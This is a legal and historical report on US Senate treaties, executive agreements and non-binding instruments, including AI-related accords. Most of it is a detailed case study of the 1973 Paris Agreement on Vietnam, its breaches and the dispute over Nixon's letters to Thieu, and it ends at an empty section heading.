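# AI accords made without Senate consent, and whether they bind developers

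## Treaties, executive agreements and non-binding commitments in US law

An accord is a commitment between governments, or between governments and companies, whether or not it is legally binding. Most accords on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) have never gone before the US Senate, and many create no legal obligation for anyone. The second fact does not follow from the first, though people often confuse the two. The United States can bind itself under international law without a Senate vote and has done so thousands of times, including in the 1973 Paris Agreement on Vietnam. It can also sign a document with "accords" in the title that binds nobody, as it did in 2020 with the Artemis Accords on space exploration.

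Much of the confusion comes from the word "treaty", which is broader in international law than in American law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end their agreements, defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". The name on the document makes no difference. Under such an agreement a state has a duty to keep the terms, and if it breaks them its partners can claim reparations or take countermeasures, as three American law professors, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, explain. (The United States signed the Convention in 1970 and has never become a party to it, though the State Department accepts much of it as a statement of existing law.)

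### The four American forms

American lawyers use "treaty" only for an agreement made under Article II of the Constitution, which this report calls a Senate treaty. The President's negotiators sign a text, and the President sends it to the Senate. Two-thirds of the senators present must consent, so 34 can block it if all 100 are present.

The Senate gives or withholds consent to a treaty, but the President ratifies it, although news reports often wrongly credit the Senate with ratification. Ratification is the formal step by which the United States accepts the obligation towards its partners, and a President who has the Senate's consent may still decline to take it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), binding agreements generally take effect only once they have met any domestic and international requirements and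 the President has ratified them or otherwise formally consented. A President can therefore ratify an agreement that the Senate never saw, although people would ordinarily call it unratified.

Presidents now send few treaties to the Senate. Bradley and colleagues estimate that Bill Clinton sent about 23 a year, George W. Bush 12 and Barack Obama five. Donald Trump sent a total of five in the first three and a half years of his first term. In 2015, a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the nuclear deal with Iran was not going to the Senate. He answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

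Most binding agreements are executive agreements, which bind the United States internationally just as Senate treaties do but don't need a two-thirds Senate vote. If Congress authorises the agreement beforehand by statute, or approves the finished text by statute, it is called a congressional-executive agreement and needs only ordinary majorities in both houses. The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department cites statutes more often than any other source of authority for its executive agreements. Some of those statutes do not mention international agreements. For example, the department cited an existing treaty and a law that set aside the money as its authority for an agreement to compensate Canada for flood protection on the Columbia River. An earlier Senate treaty can also supply the authority, though the department seldom relies on one alone.

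A sole executive agreement rests only on the President's own constitutional powers. Most commentators confine such agreements to matters closely tied to those powers, such as recognising a foreign government or settling claims between countries. The executive branch interprets the powers more broadly. Since 2023 the State Department has cited Article II alone for a security agreement with Ukraine, status-of-forces agreements with Ecuador and Paraguay, and the multilateral agreement that established the Board of Peace. It usually invokes the "conduct of foreign relations", a phrase that does not appear in the Constitution. The courts have said little about how far the President's power to make these agreements extends.

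Non-binding instruments need no vote, and the executive branch maintains that it can make them on practically any topic. Secretary of State Robert Lansing gave senators an early description of such an instrument in 1919, when he said that an understanding with Japan about China declared American policy only "as long as the President and the State Department want to continue that policy".

| Form | Who must approve it | Does it bind under international law? | Who can end it for the United States |
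|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present consent; the President ratifies | Yes | In practice the President, on the treaty's exit terms; Congress's role is unsettled |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses, by ordinary statute, before or after the negotiation | Yes | In practice the President, on its exit terms; only Congress can repeal the statute behind it |
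| Sole executive agreement | The President alone, within presidential powers | Yes | The President, on its exit terms |
| Non-binding instrument | The President or an agency | No | The President or the agency, at any time |

The rules for ending agreements, in the last column, are less settled than the others. Article II sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them, and presidents have withdrawn from them on their own authority. When members of Congress challenged Jimmy Carter's termination of the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding whether he had the power to do it. Under international law, a party to any of the three binding forms normally has to follow the agreement's withdrawal clause or get its partners' consent. The treaty lawyer Duncan Hollis notes in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (2026) that either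 side can usually drop a non-binding instrument at once, with no legal sanction.

An international agreement is self-executing if US courts can enforce it without a further act of Congress. An agreement that is not self-executing still binds the United States towards its partners, but judges will not enforce it until Congress passes a law to carry it out. Non-binding instruments are not federal law, although an agency may follow one in its regulations and Congress may write one into a statute.

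### Telling a binding agreement from a non-binding one

The line between binding and non-binding agreements is sharp in theory, but states disagree about which side their own agreements fall on, partly because they use different tests. The United States looks mainly at what the parties intended, while on a rival view the text, subject and context decide the matter regardless of intent. Bradley and colleagues list several disputes. In the 1990s the United States regarded certain defence memoranda with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom as binding, but those countries did not. Iran insisted that the 2015 nuclear deal was binding, while the United States called it a political commitment. The State Department told a senator that a 2019 migration agreement with Mexico was binding, but according to a US government lawyer, Mexico disagreed.

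Negotiators signal whether they intend a text to be binding mostly through its verbs. The State Department advises them to keep "shall", "agree" and "undertake" out of a non-binding text and to write "should", "intend to" or "expect to". In the Paris climate agreement of 2015, the Obama administration secured "should" in place of "shall" in the provision on national emission targets. This kept the targets non-binding, although the agreement is otherwise a treaty in the international sense. Binding targets would probably have required consent from Congress, which the administration had little hope of getting.

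A partner has less reason to rely on a promise that the other side can drop freely, and foreign governments can judge the depth of support for an agreement partly from a vote in Congress. George W. Bush first proposed a non-binding arms reduction agreement to Vladimir Putin, who insisted on a binding one, partly to constrain the United States. But compliance with binding agreements also depends heavily on self-interest, reciprocity and reputation, because international courts can seldom enforce them. The legal difference therefore matters less in practice than the words "binding" and "non-binding" suggest.

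### What the executive branch must report to Congress

Since the Vietnam era, Congress has tried to keep track of international agreements made without Senate consent. A Senate subcommittee created in 1969 found that the executive branch had made military assistance and base agreements without telling Congress. Congress responded with the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972. The Act required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every binding international agreement other than a Senate-approved treaty within 60 days of its taking effect, but it did not give Congress a vote on these agreements.

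According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), the State Department's rules under the Act exempted from reporting all non-binding commitments, trivial undertakings, and arrangements that lacked "precision and specificity". An agency could therefore avoid reporting a deal by making it non-binding. Congress narrowed this gap in December 2022 with an amendment that took effect in September 2023.

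The amended text is in the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*. Every month the Secretary of State must give congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of all agreements the government concluded in the previous month, which now include Senate treaties. The Secretary must report again when an agreement takes effect, and the State Department must publish the text within 120 days of that date, with exceptions for classified material, certain military matters and some foreign aid. Each agreement must come with a detailed description of its legal authority. The same duties now cover some non-binding instruments, which the Act calls "qualifying".

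An instrument qualifies if it meets two conditions. First, the other party must be a foreign government, an international organisation or some other foreign entity. A promise that American companies make to their own President has no foreign party, so it falls outside the Act however important it is. Second, either the instrument "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or the chair or ranking member of one of the two committees has written to the Secretary about it. The ranking member is the senior member of the minority party, so the opposition can trigger the duty by letter. The ranking member of the Senate committee did this in April 2025, asking for the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people the United States had removed. The Secretary provided the diplomatic notes with the following month's report.

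The State Department published its criteria for the "significant impact" test in the Federal Register (2023). The criteria leave officials a great deal of discretion. Officials weigh, among other things, how much the instrument matters to relations with another country, whether it affects the rights of people in the United States, whether carrying it out would require a change in US law, and whether Congress or the public takes an interest.

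The definition leaves a larger gap, because it excludes any instrument that rests on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or any part of the intelligence community. The exclusion depends on whose authority the officials use, so an instrument on a military subject can still fall under the Act. The State Department has reported one such instrument on AI, the multilateral Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. If the Pentagon had concluded the same text under its own authorities, Congress would have had no right under the Act to see it.

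Despite the duty to explain legal authority, the department gave the same ground for its non-binding instruments in every statement it published through July 2026: the President's power under Article II to represent the nation in foreign affairs. It used identical wording for the AI understanding and for the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in Islamabad in June 2026. For binding agreements, it generally cites particular statutes, treaties or constitutional provisions. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that the explanations were limited because the department's monthly form does not ask agencies which authority they relied on, although its own regulations tell them to supply it.

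The audit covered October 2023 to March 2025, when the department reported 311 agreements and instruments, 90 of them late. By Hollis's account, 88 of the 311 were non-binding. The department met the 120-day publication deadline about half the time, for an estimated 78 per cent of non-binding instruments and 38 per cent of binding agreements. These figures cover only what agencies chose to submit. Auditors did not look for unreported agreements, and the department rejected their recommendation that it periodically ask agencies to confirm that they had reported everything.

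Under the State Department's current rules (eCFR), a breach of the reporting procedures, such as a missed deadline, does not affect the validity of a binding agreement or the status of a non-binding instrument. Congress has twice retaliated against late reporting, in 1988–89 and 2005–07, by withholding money for the agreements concerned. Courts may now add some pressure. On 31 August 2026, a federal judge in Washington allowed the publisher of *Lawfare*, an online legal magazine, to proceed with most of a suit over late and missing publication. Even full compliance would give Congress information but no veto, as the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out in distinguishing transparency from consent.

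### Counting the non-binding agreements

Before the amendment, nobody, including the State Department, knew how many non-binding instruments the United States had made. To count them, Bradley and colleagues built two databases that together contain more than 3,000.

One of the researchers' two datasets holds over 800 joint statements and communiqués, which governments issue after high-level meetings. The researchers collected these public texts from White House and State Department releases and from the State Department's yearly digest of legal practice. The other dataset holds more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements, which look like contracts, often with numbered articles and termination clauses. Many of these were not public. The team checked 82 agencies and offices, found substantial online collections at only eleven, and sent 23 Freedom of Information Act requests to seek the rest.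 They then sued the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security, which had been among the least responsive.

The formal agreements came from 34 agencies. Defense had 540 in the collection and Energy 318, both more than the State Department's 252, even though State is supposed to oversee American diplomacy. Over half dealt with cooperation between regulators, and about as many provided for exchanges of information. Much of this work is routine, and a binding text would add little to it because each side can stop cooperating if the other does. Agencies tend to be stricter when money is involved. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires a binding agreement for any exchange of funds or staff.

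Drafters often ignored the State Department's advice on wording. The word "will", which the department warns against, appeared in 69 per cent of the formal agreements, and "shall" in 45 per cent. Even among agreements that expressly disclaimed any binding force, 31 per cent contained "shall". A reader therefore cannot judge an accord's legal status from its tone. Its subject is not a reliable guide either. In 2013 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made a binding agreement with Vietnam and a non-binding one with Australia on exchanging nuclear safety information, under almost the same title and with little difference in content.

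The number of non-binding agreements rose over the three decades, faster from the late 2000s, while the number of binding ones fell. By 2016, when the comparison ends, the non-binding total was starting to overtake the binding total. Some of the apparent rise may be due to agencies having digitised fewer of their older agreements. But the data included every binding agreement the government had reported to Congress, while the non-binding data had large gaps, so the comparison probably understates the shift towards non-binding agreements. Nearly all the officials the researchers interviewed also said their agencies were using non-binding agreements more.

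Bradley and colleagues feared that the State Department would read the new reporting duty narrowly. Its yearly digest, meant to cover "significant" developments, had included only 112 of the more than 2,300 formal agreements they found for 1989 to 2019, or fewer than four a year. They look too pessimistic so far, since 88 instruments were reported in eighteen months, a far higher rate. Their worry about the defence exemption has held up better. In the freedom-of-information case, the Pentagon identified more than 6,000 documents that might be non-binding agreements, more than the researchers had found in the rest of the government combined. One government lawyer told them that the Pentagon concludes "many hundreds and hundreds" every year. The 2022 amendment does not require the Pentagon to report any of these agreements.

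## What the 1973 Paris Agreement required and which parts were kept

Four parties signed the Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Viet-Nam on 27 January 1973: the United States, North Vietnam, South Vietnam and the Provisional Revolutionary Government, which represented the Viet Cong insurgents in the South. It took effect when it was signed. President Richard Nixon never sent it to the Senate, and Congress did not approve it by statute, so under US law it was a sole executive agreement.

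Like other executive agreements, the 1973 Paris Agreement bound the United States under international law without Senate consent. Its central clauses set out what the parties "shall" do. The US government registered it with the United Nations on 13 May 1974, and the UN published it in volume 935 of its Treaty Series. Member states must register their treaties and other international agreements under the UN Charter. Registration is good evidence that a government regards a text as binding, though it does not make the text binding.

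South Vietnam did not recognise the Provisional Revolutionary Government, so the negotiators prepared two versions of the agreement. Only the version signed by just the United States and North Vietnam referred to that government, according to *Paris Peace Accords signed*, an article from the History television channel. The two Southern parties would have to run the ceasefire together, although they had not agreed to name each other.

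### The main terms

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and Le Duc Tho of North Vietnam's Politburo negotiated the agreement, mostly in secret. Under their bargain, the Americans would leave and get their prisoners back, the South Vietnamese president, Nguyen Van Thieu, would stay in office, and about 123,000 North Vietnamese troops would remain in the South.

Articles 2 and 3 ordered a ceasefire across South Vietnam from 8 a.m. Saigon time on 28 January and required every unit to remain "in place". Article 2 also required the United States to stop attacking the North and clear the mines it had laid in Northern ports. Article 5 gave American and allied forces sixty days to withdraw. Article 8 required the parties to return captured soldiers and foreign civilians during the withdrawal, finishing by the day the last troops left. The parties also had to help one another account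 for the missing, and the two Southern parties had to try to settle the release of Vietnamese civilian detainees within ninety days.

Article 7 barred sending new troops, advisers or weapons into South Vietnam. Each side could replace equipment lost or worn out after the ceasefire, but only one for one, with the same type of equipment, and under international supervision. Under Article 15, North and South could reunify only by peaceful means and had to respect the demilitarised zone between them until then. Article 20 required foreign armies to leave Laos and Cambodia but set no deadline. In Article 21 the United States agreed to help rebuild the North, without specifying an amount.

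The political terms were the vaguest. Under Article 12 the two Southern parties would set up a National Council of National Reconciliation and Concord to organise elections, and would do their utmost to reach a full political settlement within ninety days. Thieu suspected the council was a coalition government in disguise. According to the State Department, Kissinger reassured him that it could act only if all its members agreed, which gave both Thieu and his opponents an absolute veto.

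### Supervision by unanimous consent

A Four-Party Joint Military Commission of the signatories would police the ceasefire for the first sixty days, and then a Two-Party Commission of the two rival South Vietnamese parties would take over. The Department of Defense's briefing paper *Cease-fire Implementation* (29 January 1973) put the first commission's planned staff at 3,300, split equally among the four parties. Disputes the commissions could not settle would go to the International Commission of Control and Supervision (ICCS), to which Canada, Hungary, Indonesia and Poland each contributed 290 people. Many of them would work in teams of eight, with 26 teams spread around the country and 12 posted at border and coastal crossings.

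All these bodies needed unanimity. Hungary and Poland were communist allies of North Vietnam, while Canada and Indonesia were closer to the other side, so each Vietnamese side had friendly members on the ICCS who could block a finding against it. A member that disagreed could send the parties its own views, but these did not count as a report of the ICCS. Canada knew the problem from its 19 years on the earlier control commissions in Indochina. Policy Magazine's *The Quiet Canadians* recounts that Polish members of those commissions would do nothing to implicate North Vietnam or the Viet Cong.

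By 6 March the ICCS had completed no investigations and had four major cases open, according to a second paper in the Department of Defense's *Cease-fire Implementation* (1973) series. The Provisional Revolutionary Government had sent only 200 of its 825 people to the Four-Party Commission.

The ICCS also had difficulty with evidence. The State Department's *Minutes of Washington Special Actions Group Meeting* for 28 March 1973 record White House crisis managers discussing North Vietnamese infiltration. William Sullivan of the State Department said the United States had given its evidence to the Canadians, who did not think they could use it because it came from intercepted messages and sensors. Kissinger wanted Poland and Hungary to know that they would get no trade privileges unless their ICCS delegates behaved more impartially. Sullivan said the ICCS "isn't too effective, but it is there".

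The White House had never planned to rely on the Control Commission. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Washington Special Actions Group Meeting* held before the signing, Nixon wanted a major American intelligence effort to monitor compliance. Kissinger told the officials that he did not want people in Vietnam who would "depend on information from the Control Commission".

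Both Vietnamese sides obstructed the observers. In February, South Vietnamese military police stopped the heads of the Canadian and Indonesian delegations from attending a reception given by the Provisional Revolutionary Government. On 7 April, Communist forces shot down a clearly marked ICCS helicopter, killing all nine people aboard. Canada's foreign minister announced its withdrawal on 30 May, according to Reuters' *Canadian External Affairs Minister Mitchell Sharp Announces Canada's Withdrawal* (1973). The Canadians left at the end of July and Iran took their place. In *Between Frustration and Success* (2025), the historians Turcotte and MacFarlane nonetheless call the ICCS a "partial success" because it helped the United States. It supervised prisoner exchanges, which the parties themselves wanted to succeed.

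### The breaches, from January 1973 to April 1975

Fighting continued after the ceasefire began on the morning of 28 January. Ten minutes into the ceasefire, fourteen rockets hit a South Vietnamese headquarters south-west of Da Nang. Field reports to the Department of Defense listed 28 major and 185 minor violations in the first 24 hours. The reported dead were 684 Communist soldiers, 102 South Vietnamese and one American, a helicopter crewman hit by small-arms fire near Can Tho.

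Much of the early fighting was over which territory each side held when the ceasefire required forces to stay "in place". In the last days before it began, Communist forces attacked villages and roads throughout the South, hoping to hold them when the observers arrived. South Vietnam had planned attacks of its own. North Vietnamese troops took Sa Huynh, a small port on the country's main coastal road, on 27 January, and the South Vietnamese drove them out by 16 February. On a literal reading, the South broke the ceasefire by retaking the port, but American intelligence counted Sa Huynh among the North's attacks that had continued past the deadline. The parties had no agreed map to settle the matter, and the Two-Party Commission never drew one.

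By mid-February, Saigon was reporting 5,770 Communist and 929 South Vietnamese soldiers killed since the signing. William Stearman (1973) relayed these figures in *Ceasefire Developments*, a National Security Council staff memorandum to Kissinger, but warned that it was impossible to tell which side had started what in the Mekong Delta. He added that although Saigon described all its operations as responses, there were signs that it was mounting planned offensives.

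The CIA's *Communist Violations of the 27 January Vietnam Agreement* (1973), dated 14 May, is the most detailed American account of North Vietnam's breaches. The CIA estimated that more than 40,000 North Vietnamese personnel and over 350 tanks had reached South Vietnam or the adjoining border areas since the signing. About 25,000 of the personnel were already on their way south on 27 January, but some 16,000 set out afterwards. None of the equipment had gone through a supervised entry point. Supplies moved "almost as if there has been no Vietnam Agreement". The United States had kept its promise to stop the bombing, so trucks could now drive in daylight, which made it easier for North Vietnam to break Article 7.

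Infiltration fell from 6,300 new departures in the week after the signing to a few hundred a week or fewer in April. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the dry season, when the North normally moved its troops, was ending. A CIA official also told the March crisis meeting that the North might not need more men for the moment.

The CIA catalogued only Communist ceasefire violations. Its total of 13,004 up to 9 May came from the South Vietnamese armed forces, which had a strong incentive to overcount. Jacques Leslie's *Both Sides Found Committing Major Viet Truce Violations* (1973), a *Los Angeles Times* report based on more than 60 pages of confidential US Embassy documents, describes violations by both sides. In one four-day period in the northernmost military region, Communist forces fired 896 mortar and 10 artillery rounds, and Saigon's troops fired 6,074 artillery rounds in return.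 On 16 May a South Vietnamese company killed 53 Viet Cong and said it had been on patrol. The embassy learned the next day that the army had located a training centre, picked its best company and planned a raid. Communist forces also attacked, routing another South Vietnamese company in an ambush in the Delta on 14 May.

The United States did not fully comply either. It kept bombing Cambodia until 15 August 1973, when Congress cut off funding. According to historians' notes on the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records of Kissinger's talks with Le Duc Tho, it also stopped clearing mines at the end of April and resumed reconnaissance flights over the North to put pressure on Hanoi. In June the four parties signed a communiqué that repeated the main terms and set new dates for some of them.

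Fighting continued after the ceasefire. In the summer of 1973, South Vietnam began a major campaign to destroy or drive out a North Vietnamese division near the Cambodian border, according to *Vietnam* (1985), US Army officer William Le Gro's history of the war after the ceasefire. In December, Kissinger thought Saigon was gaining ground. On 4 January 1974, Thieu announced that the war had restarted and that the agreement was no longer in effect. Communist regular combat forces in the South grew from about 154,000 in February 1973 to an estimated 182,000 in March 1974. A U.S. Senate print written two years after the signing put South Vietnamese military deaths in 1974 at about 30,000, more than in any year of the American presence except 1972.

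North Vietnam captured all of Phuoc Long province by 6 January 1975 and launched its final offensive that spring. In April, President Gerald Ford asked the governments that had endorsed the agreement at an international conference in March 1973 to help enforce it. In press guidance now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the White House blamed "flagrant violations by Hanoi" for the crisis. Saigon fell on 30 April.

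### The clauses compared

| Article | Obligation | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | US stops attacking the North and clears its mines | Immediate start | The bombing stopped; the US suspended mine clearance twice and finished in July 1973 |
| 2 and 3 | Ceasefire in place in the South | 28 January 1973 | Both Vietnamese sides broke it from the first day |
| 5 | US and allied troops leave | 60 days | They left on time |
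| 7 | No new troops; arms only as replacements | None; until a new government took office | North Vietnam broke it throughout |
| 8 | Return of American prisoners | 60 days | North Vietnam and its allies returned them, after one delay |
| 8 | Return of Vietnamese prisoners and detainees | 60 days for soldiers, 90 for civilians | The exchange ended in March 1974, with the numbers in dispute |
| 12 | National Council and elections | 90 days for a political settlement | The parties never formed the council or held the elections |
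| 15 | Peaceful reunification; respect for the demilitarised zone | None | North Vietnam moved troops and supplies through the zone, then reunified the country by force |
| 20 | Foreign forces leave Laos and Cambodia | None | Most North Vietnamese forces stayed |
| 21 | US aid for reconstruction | None | The US refused to pay, citing North Vietnam's breaches |

A later CIA report, *Communist Violations of the Vietnam and Laos Settlement Agreements and Related Developments*, said that a North Vietnamese divisional headquarters and two of its regiments had left northern Laos. Other regiments remained from a force that the agency had estimated at 85,000 in May 1973, and its analysts thought the North had concluded that it could hold its position there with fewer men.

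The American withdrawal was also more complete on paper than in practice. The United States had 23,516 troops in Vietnam at the signing, and their command closed on 29 March 1973, according to Military Assistance Command, Vietnam's *Command History*. But the Pentagon planned to keep 50 military personnel in Saigon as attachés and support staff, with up to 1,200 civilian employees and 5,500 contractors to help South Vietnam's forces with supplies and training. It also moved about 750 headquarters staff to Thailand, ready to direct air operations across the region.

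### Why the troop and prisoner clauses held

Before the signing, Nixon's advisers agreed that neither the American withdrawal nor the mine clearance should finish until North Vietnam and its allies had released every prisoner. The Department of Defense divided the withdrawal into four stages of fifteen days and planned to set the size of the last two after seeing how the releases went. The Navy could have cleared the port of Haiphong in 47 days, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff had orders not to finish before the last prisoner was free.

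Under this arrangement, North Vietnam released a first group of prisoners on 12 February and a smaller one on 18 February, but it missed the next release date, about thirty days after the signing. Its delegates blamed a shortage of flights between Saigon and Hanoi but turned down the loan of an American transport plane. The United States suspended its troop withdrawal, and its minesweepers waited off Haiphong. On 4 and 5 March, North Vietnam and the Provisional Revolutionary Government freed 136 more Americans, which brought the total to 299 out of 585, and US troops began leaving again. The last troops and the remaining acknowledged prisoners went home together at the end of the month.

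Anyone could check the return of American prisoners, because the Communist parties had handed over lists of names that could be compared with the men getting off the planes. Saigon and the Communists had no agreed list of Vietnamese prisoners. Saigon believed that its enemies held 31,810 of its soldiers, and had got back 5,018 by 28 March. The CIA could not say how many were still held, because Saigon's figure included men who might have died or deserted. The gap was wider for civilians. Saigon had a list of 67,501 names, while the Communists at first admitted to holding 140 and eventually agreed to release 637. Without an agreed total, neither side could show that the other had released too few prisoners.

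The withdrawal and the prisoner releases might have happened without the agreement. Nixon had been taking troops out since 1969 and wanted the rest home, and North Vietnam badly wanted them gone. Shared interest surely explains much of the result, but it doesn't explain the timing. Hanoi stopped the releases when it saw a chance to extract more, and resumed them after Washington had stopped its side of the exchange.

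The prisoners gave North Vietnam some protection as well. On 13 March the White House crisis group concluded that bombing the supply trails in Laos would be the best military response to a coming offensive, but only after the third group of prisoners was out. Pentagon analysts had already described the prisoners as Hanoi's only significant leverage over the United States, and said that leverage was rapidly disappearing. The Department of Defense's March paper warned that the United States would also have less to bargain with as the sixty days ran out, since few troops would be left to hold back and few mines left to clear. It reported no progress on accounting for the missing, although 1,269 men the United States had listed as missing in action appeared on neither Communist list.

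American intelligence tracked North Vietnamese trucks and tanks week by week, but the United States could do little with the information once the exchange was over. In April it suspended mine clearance and other commitments, and by doing so obtained a new set of promises in the June communiqué. Kissinger told Nixon that "we gave up nothing of substance" in return. Nixon congratulated him and called it his hardest negotiation "because you had no cards".

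## Whether Senate consent would have saved the 1973 Paris Agreement

The failure of the 1973 Paris Agreement invites a simple argument against AI accords made without the Senate:

1. The 1973 Paris Agreement did not have the Senate's consent.
2. It collapsed.
3. It collapsed because it did not have the Senate's consent.
4. Most AI accords do not have the Senate's consent either.
5. Therefore they will collapse too.

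Premise 1 is true, and premise 4 is broadly true. Premise 2 is true of the ceasefire, the ban on reinforcements and the political settlement, but not of the clauses on American troops and prisoners. Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would be weak, because one case cannot show that a lack of consent ruins accords in general. But the argument depends mostly on the causal claim in premise 3, and there is a serious case for that claim.

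### The promises to Thieu

Thieu's main objection to the draft agreement was that it left North Vietnamese troops in the South. Nixon could not negotiate their withdrawal, so he promised Thieu that he would use force if Hanoi broke the terms. On 14 November 1972 he gave Thieu his "absolute assurance" that he intended "swift and severe retaliatory action" against any breach. He added that the planned international supervision mattered far less than the two allies' determination to make the agreement work. Six of his letters from late 1972 are in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, in a folder headed *Vietnam*.

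Nixon's promises to Thieu grew firmer as the signing approached. In *Text of Letter from President Nixon to President Thieu*, dated 17 December, Nixon (1972) wrote that the bombing of North Vietnam, which began the next day, was meant to end the conflict quickly and to show how he would respond to a violation. On 5 January he promised to "respond with full force", in the *Letter from Richard Nixon to Nguyen Van Thieu* (1973). Winston Lord, the Kissinger aide who drafted letters to Thieu, confirmed in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) that this meant bombing the North.

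Nixon also used Congress to pressure Thieu. His letter of 20 January is in Kissinger's *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, a cable to the US ambassador in Saigon. Nixon warned that even Senators Barry Goldwater and John Stennis, who had steered aid to Saigon through Congress for four years, were saying publicly that aid could not continue if Thieu refused reasonable terms. He wanted an answer by noon the next day. That evening he would tell congressional leaders "in general terms" what he was going to do, but he did not propose to ask them to approve the promise of retaliation.

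Nixon knew that his promise to respond to violations of the agreement depended on support at home. In his letter of 14 November 1972, he told Thieu that he could react effectively only if the American public supported him.

### The 1973 funding cut-offs

In March 1973 Nixon and his officials hinted publicly that the United States might intervene again. On 3 May he told Congress in a report that North Vietnam would risk a renewed confrontation if it broke the agreement. Congress responded by cutting off funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Somalia* (2007), Congress designed the funding bans to stop Nixon from sending back troops or bombers if North Vietnam violated the ceasefire.

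| Law | Signed | What it barred | Recorded votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Supplemental Appropriations Act, 1973 | 1 July 1973 | Spending on US combat in or over Indochina after 15 August; use of the Act's funds to rebuild North Vietnam | House 278–124, Senate 72–14 |
| Continuing appropriations resolution for 1974 | 1 July 1973 | Spending on US combat in, over or off the shores of Indochina from 15 August | House 266–75, Senate 73–16 |
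| State Department authorisation act, section 13 (the Case–Church Amendment) | 18 October 1973 | Spending on US involvement in hostilities there, or on any aid to North Vietnam, unless Congress specifically authorised it | Senate 67–15 |

The Case–Church Amendment, the best known of these measures, became law in October, two months after the bombing stopped on 15 August, according to the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Use of Funding Cutoffs Since 1970 Involving U.S. Military Forces* (2007). The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Case-Church Amendment Deadline Halts All U.S. Bombing* nevertheless links it to the end of the air war. The two appropriations measures of 1 July were in force when the bombing stopped. The Case–Church Amendment made the ban harder to escape because it also covered money that Congress might appropriate later.

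Supporters of the causal premise can cite this history. North Vietnam had more reason to hold back while it feared American bombers. Nixon alone had promised to send them. Congress had never endorsed the promise, and within six months of the signing had made it impossible to keep. Lord thought the North Vietnamese "figured all of this out". He blamed the loss of the bombing threat, Watergate's weakening of Nixon and the decline in aid to Saigon, though he left open whether more aid would have made much difference.

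A Senate debate in early 1973 would probably have forced someone to say who would enforce the agreement. If two-thirds of the senators had endorsed retaliation, Hanoi would have faced a more credible threat, and members would have found it awkward to vote to cut off the money a few months later. If the Senate had refused, Thieu would have learned how little the assurance was worth while he could still act on that knowledge. Refusal seems much more likely. It would have spared Saigon a false hope, which is a benefit of asking for consent, but it would not have made the ceasefire last.

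### The dispute over the letters in 1975

The letters became a public issue in April 1975, when South Vietnam was close to defeat. Senator Henry Jackson, citing an unnamed source, accused the administration of making secret promises to Thieu. Press Secretary Ron Nessen conceded that Nixon had written privately but said the letters made no commitments that Nixon had not also stated in public, according to Time's *Seeking the Last Exit from Viet Nam*. Kissinger had repeatedly said in 1973 that "there are no secret understandings". Senator Frank Church called the letters "another cobblestone in a long road of deceit".

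On 8 April a White House aide compiled copies of the six letters from 1972. In a statement prepared for the next day's press briefing, the White House again maintained that the private exchanges did not differ in substance from the public record. It also said that the 1973 law had ruled out a military response in any case.

The claim was partly fair. Nixon publicly threatened North Vietnam in his report of 3 May 1973, and Congress evidently took the threat seriously, since it legislated against carrying it out. But a public warning to an enemy does not commit a President to act. Nixon had given South Vietnam an "absolute assurance" to obtain its signature, and Congress did not know that Saigon had signed on that basis. Tran Van Lam, who had signed the agreement as South Vietnam's foreign minister, told Time that Saigon had interpreted the promise of a "vigorous" reaction in light of what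 American forces were doing at the time, mining Haiphong harbour and bombing with B-52s.

On 30 April, the day Saigon fell, a former South Vietnamese planning minister, Nguyen Tien Hung, released some of the letters in Washington. Senator James Abourezk, who was about to hold hearings on executive agreements, asked President Ford on 2 May for four of Nixon's letters and two of Thieu's. The hearings took place on 13–15 May without them. In a reply dated 27 May, the White House refused the request, citing the confidentiality of exchanges between heads of state. The reply is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nixon* file on requests for the former President's papers.

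In its refusal, the White House also told Abourezk that neither Ford's administration nor Nixon's had ever regarded the documents as "a contractual agreement binding upon the U.S. Government", and that Congress had already received every document that could be read as an undertaking between governments. If the letters had been binding, the Case-Zablocki Act would have required the administration to send them to Congress. The White House could defend withholding the letters by denying that they were binding, but this meant conceding that Thieu had never held more than a statement of what Nixon intended to do.

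Senator Mike Mansfield renewed the Foreign Relations Committee's request on 2 June. White House lawyer Barry Roth described another obstacle in a memo of 4 June, held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *National Security Council* file. He advised that a court order in the litigation over Nixon's papers barred their release without Nixon's consent. Nixon's lawyer had said that Nixon objected and would probably go to court. Nixon could therefore still help to keep the promises he had made from the Senate ten months after he resigned.

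The affair contributed to a wider effort to regain control over executive agreements. At hearings in July 1976, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty Powers Resolution* (1977), Senator Dick Clark listed treaties that recent presidents had sent to the Senate, on shrimp fishing off Brazil and the legal status of three uninhabited coral reefs in the Caribbean. Presidents had used executive agreements, however, for military bases in Spain and economic commitments to the Soviet Union. Under Clark's resolution, the Senate could declare that an agreement should have been a treaty, after which any senator could object to a bill funding it. The Senate did not adopt the resolution.

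### What a Senate vote could not have done

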